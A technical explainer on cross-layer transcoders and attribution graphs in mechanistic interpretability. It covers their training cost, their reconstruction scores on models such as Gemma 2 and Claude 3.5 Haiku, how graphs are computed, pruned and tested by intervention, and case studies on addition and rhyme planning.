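In a model with L layers, layer-1 features need L decoder matrices, layer-2 features need L − 1, and so on, which gives L(L + 1)/2 in total. Google's Gemma 2 2B has 26 layers, so PLTs need 26 decoder matrices and a CLT needs 351. Both need 26 encoder matrices, so with the same number of features the CLT has about seven times as many parameters overall.

A CLT for Gemma 2 2B with 2 million features, spread evenly over the layers, has about 67 billion parameters, roughly 25 times as many as the model itself. Each feature has one encoder vector and an average of 13.5 decoder vectors, and each vector has 2,304 entries, one for each dimension of the model's residual stream.

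Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training such a CLT on 1 billion tokens would take about 210 hours on one H100, a data-centre GPU, running at half its theoretical speed. For Gemma 2 9B, which has 42 layers, they estimate 3,844 hours to train a CLT with 5 million features on 3 billion tokens. A machine with eight H100s would need a little over a day for the smaller run and about 20 days for the larger one. These estimates cover only arithmetic, and moving data between GPUs can be the bottleneck. In Anthropic's setup, a CLT needs n times the network bandwidth of PLTs, where n is the number of layers in the model.

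Training runs outside Anthropic fit these estimates. Draye and colleagues, at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, the University of Toronto and other institutions, trained a CLT with about a million features on Llama 3.2 1B, a 16-layer model from Meta. Training on 300 million tokens took 17 hours on eight H100s, or 136 GPU-hours. The researchers computed the activations for those tokens once and stored them, using compression to reduce the disk space needed from about 20 terabytes to about 4. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) lists publicly released CLTs for Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 2 2B. A well-equipped university group can therefore train a CLT for a small model.

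Even Google DeepMind released CLTs only for the two smallest Gemma 3 models, with 270 million and 1 billion parameters. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) describes the collection, released in December 2025, which also includes per-layer transcoders for Gemma 3 models of up to 27 billion parameters. To save compute, McDougall and colleagues started their multi-layer networks from features already trained on single layers. When they simply combined these features, they got repeats again, because features from different layers stood for roughly the same concept. They solved this by going through the layers in order and, for each feature they kept, removing the most similar features in later layers.

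There are several ways to reduce the computation a CLT needs. Only a few features are active on any token, so skipping the inactive ones avoids most of the decoder's computation. Anthropic had not implemented this in March 2025, but McDougall and colleagues did, and their computation then grew roughly in proportion to the number of layers instead of its square. Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues report in *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) that a similar technique made each training step 2.9 times faster on a CLT for Qwen3-8B, a 36-layer model from Alibaba. Limiting how many layers ahead a feature can write is less promising. Lindsey and colleagues tried this with crosscoders, and performance fell steadily as the range became shorter. No range kept most of the benefit with only a fraction of the computation. Ameisen and colleagues suggest an untested alternative, in which all features share one linear map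 from each layer to the next, so they don't need separate decoder vectors for every layer.

### Results on 18L and Claude 3.5 Haiku

Anthropic trained CLTs of several sizes on two models. 18L is a small research model that has been through pretraining only. Claude 3.5 Haiku was a commercial model at the time. The largest CLTs had these results:

| | 18L | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
|---|---|---|
| Features, all layers together | 10 million | 30 million |
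| Training tokens | about 3 billion | about 16 billion |
| Normalised reconstruction error | 11.5% | 21.7% |
| L0 (active features per token) | 88 | 235 |

L0 here counts the active features across all layers. The first layer of 18L has no MLP, so the CLT for 18L covers 17 layers, and 88 active features means about five per layer. The Haiku CLT has three times as many features as the 18L one and uses more of them on each token, but its error is almost twice as high. Larger CLTs did better on both models. Ameisen and colleagues also had language models rate how interpretable the features were, and those ratings improved with size too.

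It is unclear how far adding features alone can reduce the error. In tests on Qwen3-8B, Zhuo and colleagues, at ByteDance and two universities, found that doubling the number of features lowered the error by about 11%. At that rate, halving the error would take roughly 75 times as many features. This is an extrapolation, because they tested only a fourfold range, but it suggests that considerable error will remain at any practical size.

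Their study also raises doubts about JumpReLU. They wanted a CLT with 360 active features per token, but the JumpReLU version got no lower than 452, and 41% of its features never became active in a test window of about 8 million tokens. Their own method ranks all features from all layers together for each token and keeps the top 360. It left 3% of the features inactive and had an error of 27%, against 32% for JumpReLU. The JumpReLU version used the sparsity penalty from Gemma Scope 2 instead of Anthropic's tanh penalty, so this did not test Anthropic's exact recipe. The new method gave most of the middle layers 12 to 14 active features each and the last layer fewer than one on average. Much of the reconstruction of the final layers came from features in earlier layers.

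Anthropic also replaced all the MLP layers at once and checked how often the model's most likely next token stayed the same. With the largest CLT for 18L, it stayed the same in 50% of cases. This rate was higher than with the PLTs, and it rose with the size of the CLT.

The 50% agreement applies to moderately difficult predictions that 18L gets right. Ameisen and colleagues drew random passages from a public dataset and kept only tokens that 18L predicted correctly with a confidence below 80%. The upper limit removes tokens that are too easy to be interesting, such as the second half of a common word. Ordinary text contains many such tokens, so agreement on it would probably be higher. Zhuo and colleagues adopted a similar filter for their own tests, and also required the token to be rare and not to have appeared earlier in the prompt.

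Even so, the replacement gives a different answer in half of these cases. Errors build up from layer to layer, as they did with the GPT-2 transcoders, so Anthropic adds the missing part of each MLP output back in before drawing its graphs.

### Comparing CLTs with per-layer transcoders

The CLT was meant to make graphs simpler, and one measure of simplicity is the average number of steps from an input token to the output. On a prompt that asks for an analogy between capital cities, the average path was 2.3 steps long with a 10-million-feature CLT and 3.7 with PLTs that had the same total number of features.

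Two further measures show how much of a graph consists of features rather than error nodes, which stand for the parts of MLP outputs that the transcoders missed. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that traces back to input tokens rather than error nodes. The completeness score is more lenient because it considers only the direct inputs to each node. It is the share of those inputs, weighted by the node's importance, that does not come from error nodes. On the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", which 18L completes with "telephone", the CLT had a replacement score of 0.61 and the PLTs had 0.37. The completeness scores were nearly equal, at 0.80 and 0.78.

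Ameisen and colleagues give all these numbers alongside individual example graphs, so the numbers should not be read as averages. Their charts of averages over 260 prompts show the same pattern. Switching from PLTs to CLTs improved the average scores more than any other change they made, including adding features.

A rough calculation suggests why the replacement score differs so much between the CLT and the PLTs while the other score hardly differs. If about 80% of the input to each CLT node comes from something other than errors, a path of 2.3 steps avoids errors with probability 0.80^2.3, or 0.60. For the PLTs, the probability is 0.78^3.7, or 0.40. These results are close to the actual replacement scores of 0.61 and 0.37, although the path lengths come from a different prompt. The CLT's higher replacement score may therefore mostly reflect shorter paths, which have fewer places for an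 error to enter, and may be weak evidence of how accurately the CLT reproduces each step. The shorter paths are an advantage only if the model actually takes them.

The comparison also favors the CLT because, with equal numbers of features on 18L, a CLT has about five times as many parameters as the PLTs. Ameisen and colleagues therefore also compared the two at equal training cost, and found the CLT better on some measures and about the same on others. They conclude that CLTs are at least as cost-effective, but add that groups who find PLTs easier to train can expect interesting results from them too.

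Other groups have confirmed part of this. McDougall and colleagues drew graphs for the prompt "The National Data Authority (N" in Gemma 3 1B, and the CLT needed fewer features than the per-layer transcoders to account for any given share of the influence on the output. *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) compared the two designs in an image model and found very little difference in how well the model classified images when transcoders replaced its layers. With either design, performance held up when only late layers were replaced and fell when all of them were. There is fairly good evidence that CLTs give more compact graphs, but the evidence that they imitate a model better is mixed.

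### The Copenhagen example

Ameisen and colleagues use the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", which 18L completes with "Denmark", to show how a CLT shortens a chain of repeated features. The PLT graph contains a seven-step path made up entirely of Copenhagen features, each activating the next. In the CLT graph, these all collapse into features at layer 1.

This makes the trace easier to read, because nobody has to work out that seven features mean the same thing and group them by hand. It also makes the trace less fragile. A chain of seven features breaks if one layer's transcoder lacks a Copenhagen feature, and the researcher then can't follow the path further back.

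But the PLT graph also shows some of the Copenhagen features activating a Denmark feature, after which Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforce each other through the following layers. The CLT graph does not show this interaction. If 18L strengthens "Copenhagen" because it has already computed "Denmark", then the CLT has left out a real step of the computation.

This can happen because a CLT is trained to predict MLP outputs, but not to predict them in the right order. Suppose a late MLP layer writes information about Denmark only because an earlier layer has already identified the country. Both happen whenever the prompt mentions Copenhagen. A Copenhagen feature at layer 1 can then write the late layer's output directly, without a Denmark feature in between, and the prediction is just as accurate. The sparsity penalty is also lower, since one feature is active instead of two. Georg Lange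 and colleagues have since found evidence of such shortcuts in toy models.

Anthropic had already warned in its crosscoder note that the causal description from this kind of network probably differs from what happens in the model. The note describes the move from neurons to transcoder features to crosscoders as a series of steps away from the literal model, each making the description simpler and less direct. Adding the errors back makes the activations match exactly, but it doesn't restore a step in the model's computation that the CLT has skipped.

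PLTs cannot take this shortcut, because their features write only to their own layer, but measurements don't clearly show that they follow the model more closely overall. Ameisen and colleagues changed a feature's activation in 18L and in its replacement, and compared how the effects spread through later layers. The directions of the effects agreed about equally well for PLTs and CLTs. One layer after the change, the PLTs had the smaller error. Several layers later, errors in the largest PLTs had grown slightly faster than in the CLTs, possibly because the PLTs' longer paths gave mistakes more chances to build up. These results are averages over many features, so they can't show whether the exchange between Copenhagen and Denmark is real. To find out, a researcher would have to suppress the Denmark features in 18L itself and see whether the later Copenhagen features weaken.

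## Computing and pruning an attribution graph

Trained transcoders can replace a model's MLP layers on any text, but each attribution graph covers a single prompt. Building a graph takes two stages. The first computes the direct effect of every active feature on every later one, and the second removes most of the resulting edges, because even a short prompt can produce millions. Ameisen and colleagues published the procedure below for CLTs. It also works for PLTs, with a shorter version of one formula.

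### The local replacement model

The first step is to run the original model on the prompt and store the residual stream entering each MLP layer, the output of each MLP layer, the attention weights of every head, and the scale applied at each normalisation step. The transcoders then compute the feature activations and the predicted MLP outputs from the stored residual streams.

The predictions are always somewhat wrong. For MLP layer m at each token position, the error is

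error_m = y_m − ŷ_m

where y_m is the true output and ŷ_m is the prediction. The new model adds this vector back as a constant. The corrected output of the first layer is then exactly right, so the second layer receives the same input as in the original run, and so on up to the last layer. Errors therefore can't build up as they did when transcoders replaced all the MLP layers of GPT-2 small.

The local replacement model consists of the transcoders, the errors, the stored attention weights and the stored scales. It has the same activations and logits as the original model on this prompt, but the stored values would be wrong on any other. Ameisen and colleagues compare this to a Taylor approximation, which matches a function at one point and is less accurate elsewhere.

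The exact match doesn't show that the transcoders are good. A transcoder that predicted zero everywhere would give the same match, because the error would then contain the whole MLP output. The local replacement model is useful for its linearity. With the attention weights and normalisation scales fixed, the only remaining nonlinear step is each feature's activation function.

### Nodes

The graph has four kinds of node:

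- Each token in the prompt has a token node, whose output is the token's embedding vector.
- Each active feature has a feature node at every position where it is active, so a feature that is active on three tokens has three nodes.
- Each MLP layer has an error node at every position, whose output is the error vector.
- Each candidate next token has an output node.

On a ten-token prompt, the largest CLT for 18L would give about 880 feature nodes and 170 error nodes. A feature that another feature has switched off gets no node, even if its absence is the reason for the model's answer.

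Token nodes and error nodes have no incoming edges, so every trace ends at one or the other. A trace is complete only if it ends at a token, because the graph does not show where an error node's contribution came from.

A model usually gives some probability to several next tokens, so the researcher has to decide which of them get nodes. The open library *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) gives nodes to the most likely tokens until they cover 95% of the probability, with a maximum of ten tokens. It can also trace the difference between two logits, which helps to explain why a model preferred one token to another.

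An output node reads the final residual stream with its token's unembedding vector, whose dot product with the stream gives the token's logit. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* first subtracts the average unembedding vector of the whole vocabulary from the token's vector. This removes effects that change every logit by the same amount, since such changes don't affect the probabilities.

### Edges

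The weight of an edge is the direct linear effect of a source node s on a target node t. For a source that is a feature,

edge(s → t) = a_s × w(s → t)

Here a_s is the source's activation, and w(s → t) is the virtual weight, the effect on t of one unit of that activation. More precisely, it is the derivative of t's preactivation (its value before the activation function) with respect to a_s, with everything nonlinear held constant. If s is in layer k and t is in layer m, then

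w(s → t) = d_s,k · g_k + d_s,k+1 · g_k+1 + … + d_s,m−1 · g_m−1

The vector d_s,l is s's decoder vector for the output of MLP layer l. The vector g_l is the gradient of t's preactivation with respect to the residual stream at s's token position, at the point where MLP layer l writes. For a PLT feature, only the first term remains.

Suppose s is in layer 3 with an activation of 2.0, t is in layer 6, and the three dot products are 0.3, 0.1 and 0.2. The virtual weight is 0.6 and the edge is 1.2.

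If s and t are at the same position and no attention head connects them, every g_l is t's encoder vector, rescaled by the normalisation step. The formula then reduces to the product of decoder and encoder vectors from the previous section. In all other cases, g_l also includes routes through attention. Each head on a route contributes its attention weight and its matrices W_O W_V as factors. In a model with 12 heads per layer, two neighbouring tokens with five attention layers between them are connected by about 1.7 million routes.

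Backpropagation adds up all of these routes without listing them. For each target node, the code does three things:

1. It inserts the target's input vector as a gradient at the point where the target reads the stream. For a feature this is the encoder vector. (In PyTorch, a common machine learning library, taking the dot product of that vector with the stream and calling the backward function has the same effect.)
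2. It runs a backward pass through the original model, with gradients blocked at the MLP outputs, the attention weights and the normalisation scales.
3. At every earlier layer and position, it takes the dot product of the gradient with what each source wrote there. A token wrote its embedding, an error node wrote its error vector, and a feature wrote its decoder vectors times its activation.

Blocking the gradient at the MLP outputs makes the effects direct. Otherwise, the gradient would also flow through the original neurons, which the features are meant to replace. If feature A affects feature C only by activating feature B, the graph contains an edge from A to B and another from B to C, but none from A to C.

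One backward pass gives every edge into one target, so the number of passes equals the number of feature and output nodes, about 900 for the ten-token prompt in 18L. To save time on longer prompts, Ameisen and colleagues start from the outputs and at each step process the remaining feature that seems to influence them most. This lets them stop early, and they count the features they haven't reached as errors.

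### Why the incoming edges add up

As with the 2024 transcoders, the dot product of the target's encoder vector with the residual stream splits into one term per source, and these terms are the edges. The error nodes now have terms too, so nothing is missing from the sum:

preactivation of t = the sum of edge(s → t) over all sources s, plus a constant

The constant comes from any learned biases, which *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* treats as extra starting nodes. (In the printed version of this formula, Ameisen and colleagues sum the virtual weights alone, but the activations have to be included.)

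An active feature's preactivation equals its activation, which provides a test of the code. If the sum differs from the activation in the forward pass, a gradient has probably passed through something that should have blocked it.

A negative edge means that the source inhibits the target. The edges are exact, but only for the local replacement model, and they leave out any effect a feature has by changing the attention patterns.

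### Influence through many steps

A feature can strongly affect the output without a direct edge to it, by acting through other features. Ameisen and colleagues therefore rank nodes by adding up the strengths of all paths from each node to the output.

In a small invented graph for the Dallas prompt, the output "Austin" has incoming edges of weight 3 from a Texas feature (T), 2 from a capital-city feature (C), and 1 from an error node. T receives 3 from token 1, "Dallas", and 1 from the same error node. C receives 2 from token 2, "capital".

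The first step takes the absolute value of every edge weight and divides each node's input weights by their total, so that they sum to one. The output now receives 0.50 from T, 0.33 from C and 0.17 from the error node. T receives 0.75 from token 1 and 0.25 from the error node, and C receives 1 from token 2. These numbers go into a matrix A, with a row for each target and a column for each source.

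A contains the paths of one step. Multiplying A by itself gives the paths of two steps, each with a strength equal to the product of its edges, A³ gives the paths of three steps, and so on. The influence matrix is the sum of them all:

B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)^−1 − I

I is the identity matrix. The series always ends, because edges run only from earlier layers to later ones and no path can return to its start. In the toy graph, the row of B for the output contains these values:

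| Node | Calculation | Influence on the output |
|---|---|---|
| T | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| C | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Token 1 | 0.50 × 0.75 | 0.375 |
| Token 2 | 0.33 × 1 | 0.33 |
| Error node | 0.17 + 0.50 × 0.25 | 0.29 |

When there are several output nodes, a node's influence is its entry in the average of B's output rows, weighted by the probability of each output. In code, this is the transpose of B multiplied by the vector of output probabilities. Ameisen and colleagues omit the transpose in their pseudocode, so copying it literally gives zero for every node.

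Taking absolute values hides cancellation. If a feature receives +10 from one source and −9 from another, the net input is only +1, but the two sources count as 53% and 47% of its input. This is reasonable for someone who wants to see suppression as well as support, but it means that a node's influence is not the amount it adds to the logit. Ameisen and colleagues mention setting negative edges to zero as an alternative.

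They also checked how well influence predicts a feature's effect on the model's output. On 20 prompts, they switched off each feature in turn and measured how much the output changed. Influence predicted the change best, followed by the feature's direct edge to the output and then its activation.

### The replacement and completeness scores

From these influences, the code can calculate the two scores that Anthropic used to compare CLTs with PLTs. The replacement score is the total influence of the token nodes divided by that of the token and error nodes together. In the toy graph, the token nodes have a total influence of 0.375 + 0.33 and the error node has 0.29, so the score is about 0.71.

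These influences add up to one because every trace ends at a token or an error. The replacement score is therefore the probability that a random walk backwards from the output ends at a token, where each step goes to one of the current node's inputs with probability proportional to that input's size.

The completeness score is the average share of each node's input that comes from non-error nodes, weighted by the node's influence. In the toy graph, the output has a share of 0.83 and a weight of 1, T has a share of 0.75 and a weight of 0.50, and C has a share of 1 and a weight of 0.33. The average is 0.84. It is higher than the replacement score because it counts T's input to the output as fully explained, even though a quarter of T's own input is unexplained.

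The replacement score gives a better warning than the completeness score that a transcoder no longer fits its model. *Circuit-Diff* (2026) used an editing method called MEMIT to change a single fact in a model's weights, then graphed the edited model with a CLT trained on the original. On prompts about the edited fact, the replacement score fell by a median of about 0.3, but the completeness score fell by only about 0.06. The error nodes accounted for what the CLT could no longer describe. Neither score changed much on prompts about unedited facts. Training the CLT further on the edited model's activations, using general text, did not restore the replacement score.

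However, a high replacement score is easy to get if the number of active features is unlimited. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* points out that a graph made from all of a model's own neurons has a score of 1.0. Such a graph would be impossible to read, even though it leaves nothing out. Tests on Qwen3-8B by Zhuo and colleagues show a milder form of the problem. Their JumpReLU transcoder had the worst reconstruction error of four designs but the second-best replacement score, and they attributed that score to its larger number of active features. Scores are therefore comparable only between transcoders with a similar L0.

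### Pruning

Pruning removes nodes first and then edges. The code sorts the nodes by influence and keeps the top ones until they account for 80% of the total influence. In the toy graph, the total is 1.83. T, token 1 and C together account for 66% of it, and token 2 raises the share to 84%, so the code keeps these four and removes the error node.

This follows the rule in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, which keeps the smallest set of nodes that reaches the threshold. Ameisen and colleagues' pseudocode stops just before the threshold, so it would drop token 2 as well. In a real graph, the two rules differ by a single node. The code also has to exempt the output nodes, which have no influence on themselves and would otherwise be pruned first.

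The 80% is a share of the total influence, not of the output. A path through three features counts toward the influence of all three, so the total in the toy graph is 1.83 rather than 1. Ameisen and colleagues say the threshold corresponds only "very roughly speaking" to the share of influence on the output that survives pruning.

To prune the edges, the code first recomputes A and B for the remaining nodes. It scores each edge by multiplying the edge's share of the target's input by the target's influence, or by the target's probability if the target is an output. It then keeps the highest-scoring edges until they account for 98% of the total score. In the toy graph, T and C now supply 0.6 and 0.4 of the output's input, token 1 supplies all of T's input, and token 2 supplies all of C's. The four edges score 0.6, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.4, and the code keeps all of them.

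Real graphs shrink much more. With these thresholds, the number of nodes typically falls by a factor of 10 and the number of edges by a factor of 500. Ameisen and colleagues pruned the graph for one prompt, "The International Advanced Security Group (IA", which the model completes with "SG", at four node thresholds:

| Node threshold | Nodes left | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
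| 0.90 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.80 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.70 | 27 | 0.58 |

Ameisen and colleagues count the missing nodes as errors when they score a pruned graph, so every removal lowers the score. Going from 236 nodes to 55 removes about three-quarters of the nodes and lowers completeness by 0.17. Going from 55 to 27 removes another 28 nodes and lowers it by a further 0.12. The default is a reasonable compromise on this prompt, but they chose it by hand and call it arbitrary. At a completeness of 0.70, almost a third of the input to the important nodes is missing from the graph.

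### What Anthropic took from earlier methods

Ameisen and colleagues write that the core logic of their graphs is "essentially the same" as in Dunefsky and colleagues' method, but extended to cross-layer features. They also name Ge and colleagues as close predecessors. Both 2024 groups had already used transcoders and blocked gradients to draw a graph for one prompt, and had studied weights that stay the same across prompts. Ameisen and colleagues list four differences: cross-layer features, a more global pruning method, error nodes, and a more powerful interface for exploring the graph.

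Before Anthropic used error nodes, Samuel Marks and colleagues had included them in circuits made from SAE features. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) uses their method and draws the important errors as triangles and the features as rectangles. An appendix to *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* suggests adding the same kind of node to transcoder graphs, to account for both transcoder errors and paths that the search has left out. Ge and colleagues had also given errors their own nodes, called "uninterpretable leaf nodes", but removed them before looking for a circuit. Anthropic's contribution was to keep the error nodes in the graph and base scores on them.

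The method for computing exact edges comes from the 2024 transcoder work. Marks and colleagues worked with SAE features, so they had to use gradients to estimate effects through MLP layers. In *Decoding Dark Matter*, such estimates were accurate for most nodes, but not for the first MLP layer and the early residual stream.

The pruning method is more clearly new. It adds the weak paths together before removing anything, unlike the greedy search of 2024. Anthropic's procedure for long prompts is also greedy, but it ranks features by their total influence instead of by single paths.

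The graphs also differ in what they contain. Ge and colleagues run a single backward pass, which gives each node's total effect on the output, while Anthropic runs a separate pass for every target, which gives each individual edge. Dunefsky and colleagues treat attention heads as nodes. Anthropic merges all the routes between two features into one edge, which makes the graph smaller but hides which head carried the information.

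### Global weights and interference

The virtual weight V_ij from a feature i to a later feature j through the residual stream alone, without attention, is the same on every prompt. In principle, a researcher could compute these global weights for all pairs of features and get one map of the whole replacement model instead of a separate graph for each prompt.

The obstacle is interference. Millions of features share a residual stream with only a few thousand dimensions, so their vectors can't all be at right angles, and almost every pair has a nonzero weight. Many of these weights have no effect because the two features are never active together. Ameisen and colleagues found that many of the largest weights of an 18L feature that promotes the names of games led to features with no clear connection to games. They then sampled 1,000 features and checked about 150 million tokens. Even among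 positive weights above the 99.9999th percentile, a significant proportion joined features that were never active together in that text.

Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, write that avoiding this problem was their team's main reason for studying attribution graphs. A graph for one prompt includes only features that are active on it, so it can't include a weight between two features that are never active together.

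One remedy is to multiply each global weight by a measure of how often the two features are active together. Dunefsky and colleagues had already computed a version of this. Ameisen and colleagues use

TWERA_ij = V_ij × mean(a_i a_j) / mean(a_j)

where the means are over a large sample of text. The name stands for target-weighted expected residual attribution. If i and j are never active together, the mean of their product is zero and the connection disappears. For the game feature, this removed many of the unrelated connections and kept the sensible ones, such as a link to a feature for ultimate frisbee.

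But the same formula removes real connections. If feature i reliably switches feature j off, the two are never active together, and the value is zero even though V_ij is large and negative. The formula also gives high values to some pairs with tiny weights because both features are active so often.

Another remedy is to study a narrow task. Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku all 10,000 additions of two numbers from 0 to 99, and kept only the features that were active on at least ten of them. Most of the remaining weights made sense. For example, features that promote numbers ending in 5 received input from features for adding numbers ending in 6 and 9, and from features for adding numbers ending in 7 and 8.

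## Reading a graph and testing it on the real model

Even after pruning, an attribution graph often has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges. To interpret it, a researcher labels the important features, groups those that play the same role, and picks out a path from the prompt to the output. This path is a hypothesis about the original model, which the researcher tests by changing features while the model runs and checking whether the expected later effects follow.

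Ameisen and colleagues work through these steps on the prompt "calc: 36+59=", which Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly completes with 95.

### From features to a path

Researchers label a feature by looking at the texts that activate it, the tokens it promotes, and the features it connects to. Features in early layers often respond to a single word and those in late layers often promote a single word, so these are the easiest to label. Features in the middle layers are more abstract.

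Addition allows much more exact labels. Ameisen and colleagues plotted each feature's activity at the "=" sign for the same 10,000 sums they used to study global weights, on a grid with one axis for each number. A feature for sums near 92 shows up as a diagonal band, and a feature for adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9 shows up as regularly spaced dots. The plots also exposed mistakes. For example, the researchers had looked at ordinary text and labeled a "6 plus 9" feature as "sum ends in 5", because a 5 usually came next. Most subjects have no such check, so their labels are probably less accurate.

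In the graph for 36+59, Haiku works out the size of the answer and its last digit separately. (An underscore stands for any digits, and ~ means "about".)

- On the magnitude path, features for numbers of roughly the right size activate a feature for "~36 plus ~60", which activates a feature for "sum is ~92".
- On the ones-digit path, features for "_6" and "_9" activate a feature for "_6 + _9", which activates a feature for "sum ends in 5".

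Late features combine the two results. The number closest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95.

Ameisen and colleagues call the features in the middle of each path lookup-table features, because they work like entries in a memorised addition table. A short argument shows why some such step is necessary. A feature that reads directly from the two numbers adds a contribution from the first to a contribution from the second, so its preactivations obey

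pre(1+4) + pre(2+3) = pre(1+3) + pre(2+4)

If a "sum is 5" feature is above its threshold for both sums on the left, it must also be above it for at least one sum on the right, even though neither of the sums on the right equals 5. A single step therefore can't produce a feature for one particular sum. A neuron that applies a nonlinear function to the sum of its inputs has the same limit.

Several features usually share each role. In a prompt about the acronym of a "National Digital Analytics Group", three features respond to the word "Digital" in different cases and contexts, but all that matters for the acronym is that the word starts with D. Ameisen and colleagues combine such features into a supernode. The members should promote one another and push later features in the same direction. The edge from supernode S to supernode T is a weighted average over T's members:

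edge(S → T) = (sum over t of e_t × share_t) / (sum over t of e_t)

Here share_t is the share of member t's input that comes from S, and e_t is the share that comes from outside T. Suppose T has two members. The first gets all its input from outside T, half of it from S. The second gets 80% of its input from the first member and 10% from S. The edge from S to T is (1 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.1) / 1.2, or 0.43. A plain average would give 0.30. The weighting gives less influence to a member that gets most of its input from within T, so the second member lowers the edge less.

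Grouping features takes judgement. Ameisen and colleagues tried clustering them automatically, but no method produced all the groups they needed. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) proposes another clustering technique to reduce the manual work. The finished diagrams also leave out necessary but dull parts of the graph, such as features for "this is a maths problem". Ameisen and colleagues deliberately did not measure how much of the output the diagrams explain, and the replacement score describes the whole graph rather than the simplified diagram.

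### Changing features in the original model

The features belong to the transcoder, but researchers intervene in the original model. They change a feature's activation, calculate the resulting change in the feature's output, and add that change to the original model's MLP outputs.

With a CLT, this is complicated because a feature writes to many layers. If the researcher adds the difference at every layer while the model runs, some of the effect may count twice. The change at layer 2 may already cause the model's own layer 3 to produce a different output, and the researcher then adds the layer-3 change on top. Ameisen and colleagues avoid this with constrained patching:

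1. They run the model on the prompt and store every MLP output.
2. They choose a last layer for the intervention. For each layer up to that one, they add the change in the feature's contribution to the stored output.
3. They run the model again with the MLP outputs fixed at these values up to the chosen layer, and let the later MLP layers compute normally.

They also hold the attention patterns at their original values, so the test leaves out anything the feature does by redirecting attention.

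For the sum 36+59, they set each supernode to the negative of its original value. These were the main results:

| Supernode changed | Effect |
|---|---|
| "_6" | Ones-digit path suppressed, magnitude path mostly intact, answer 98 |
| "_9" | Ones-digit path suppressed, magnitude path mostly intact, answer 91 |
| Rough size of either number | Magnitude path suppressed, ones-digit path intact |
| "_6 + _9" | Answers spread over a range of about 5 |
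| "Sum ends in 95" | Answers spread over a wider range |

Some of this evidence is not independent of the graph. In the worked example from the previous section, a layer-3 feature has an activation of 2.0 and a virtual weight of 0.6 to a layer-6 feature. Setting the first feature to −2.0 changes its activation by −4.0, so the second feature's input changes by −4.0 × 0.6 = −2.4. The patch removes the same vectors that were used to calculate the edge, and the attention patterns are the same, so the result must agree with the graph, apart from small changes in normalisation. Ameisen and colleagues write that an experimenter gets this first step "for free".

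Suppressing "_6" is therefore almost guaranteed to reduce "_6 + _9". The effects further along are a real test, because the original model's own layers have to respond to the change there. In the Haiku experiments, the clearest test is the final answer, which keeps the right size but gets the last digit wrong. The patching procedure doesn't force this result, so it is good evidence that the two paths are separate.

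The exact digits are weaker evidence. An answer of 98 would make sense if Haiku added 9 to itself when "_6" was suppressed, since 9 + 9 = 18. By the same reasoning, suppressing "_9" should give a number ending in 2, because 6 + 6 = 12, but the answer was 91. Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading much into such numerology.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), the companion study of Haiku, reports a more precise test, in which the researchers substituted a specific alternative instead of only removing something. They found that the "_6 + _9" feature is also active outside arithmetic, including in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's founding year and the volume number together give the year of publication, 1995. When the researchers replaced the "_6 + _9" features with "_9 + _9" features, the model wrote 1998, changing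 the last digit as the label predicts.

### How often the predictions hold

Ameisen and colleagues tested influence between features in the same way as influence on the output. They switched off each feature on 20 prompts and compared the change in every later feature with the influence the graph gives for that pair. The average Spearman correlation, which measures how well two rankings agree and has a maximum of 1, was 0.72.

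The agreement is fairly strong, but the test was lenient in two ways. It used absolute values, so it did not check whether a feature excites or inhibits another. Each patch also covered the feature's own layer and the next two, so some of the agreement at nearby layers was automatic.

A second test, which Ameisen and colleagues also used to compare CLTs with PLTs, makes the same change in the original model and in the local replacement model and compares the effects. One layer after the change, the two effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. The normalised squared error was about 0.4, as it would be for two vectors of equal length with that cosine (2 × (1 − 0.8)). At this distance, the replacement model gets the size of an effect about right and its direction roughly right.

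The agreement then falls with every layer, much faster for the sizes than for the directions. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the frozen normalisation causes the errors in size. Larger CLTs did slightly worse on direction and clearly worse on size, even though they reconstruct the model's activations better.

The interventions on individual prompts worked well, but they are a less demanding test. They change whole supernodes, check only whether other features and outputs go up or down, and usually use the last layer that gives the strongest effect. The researchers also choose the strength of the change by trial. Setting features to zero often does too little, so they use negative multiples of the original value. In the acronym prompt, suppressing the "say _A" supernode had little effect at −1 and a visible one at −5. The researchers suspect that they need these larger changes because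 the features capture only part of each mechanism. The evidence therefore supports claims about which features matter and the direction of their effects, but not the precise edge weights.

### What the method found in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Lindsey and colleagues applied the method to a range of behaviours in Haiku. They informally estimate that it gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published cases are the successes. Even in these, they say, the explanation covers only a small fraction of what the model does. They fixed their labels and supernodes before measuring the effects of interventions, which makes it harder to adjust the explanation to fit the results.

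The best-known case concerns rhyme. Asked to complete a couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Haiku wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The graph contained features for "rabbit" and "habit" that were already active on the line break, before the second line began. The researchers had expected the model to choose a rhyme only when it reached the last word.

Several interventions support this reading. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, Haiku rewrote the line so that it led naturally to "habit". The features also affected words in the middle of the line, such as "like". When the researchers suppressed both candidates and added a feature for "green", the last word changed only if they did this at the line-break token.

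They then injected "rabbit" and "green" into a random sample of 25 poems. Haiku ended the line with the injected word in 70% of cases, although one of the published successes ends in "hare". Injection shows only that information at the line break can determine the ending. The suppression experiments are more informative about planning, because the line changes when they remove features that Haiku had activated by itself. The researchers found such features in only about half of the poems they examined. Either Haiku does not always plan, or the CLT lacks features for some of the planned words. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* later tested for planning in open models of different sizes.

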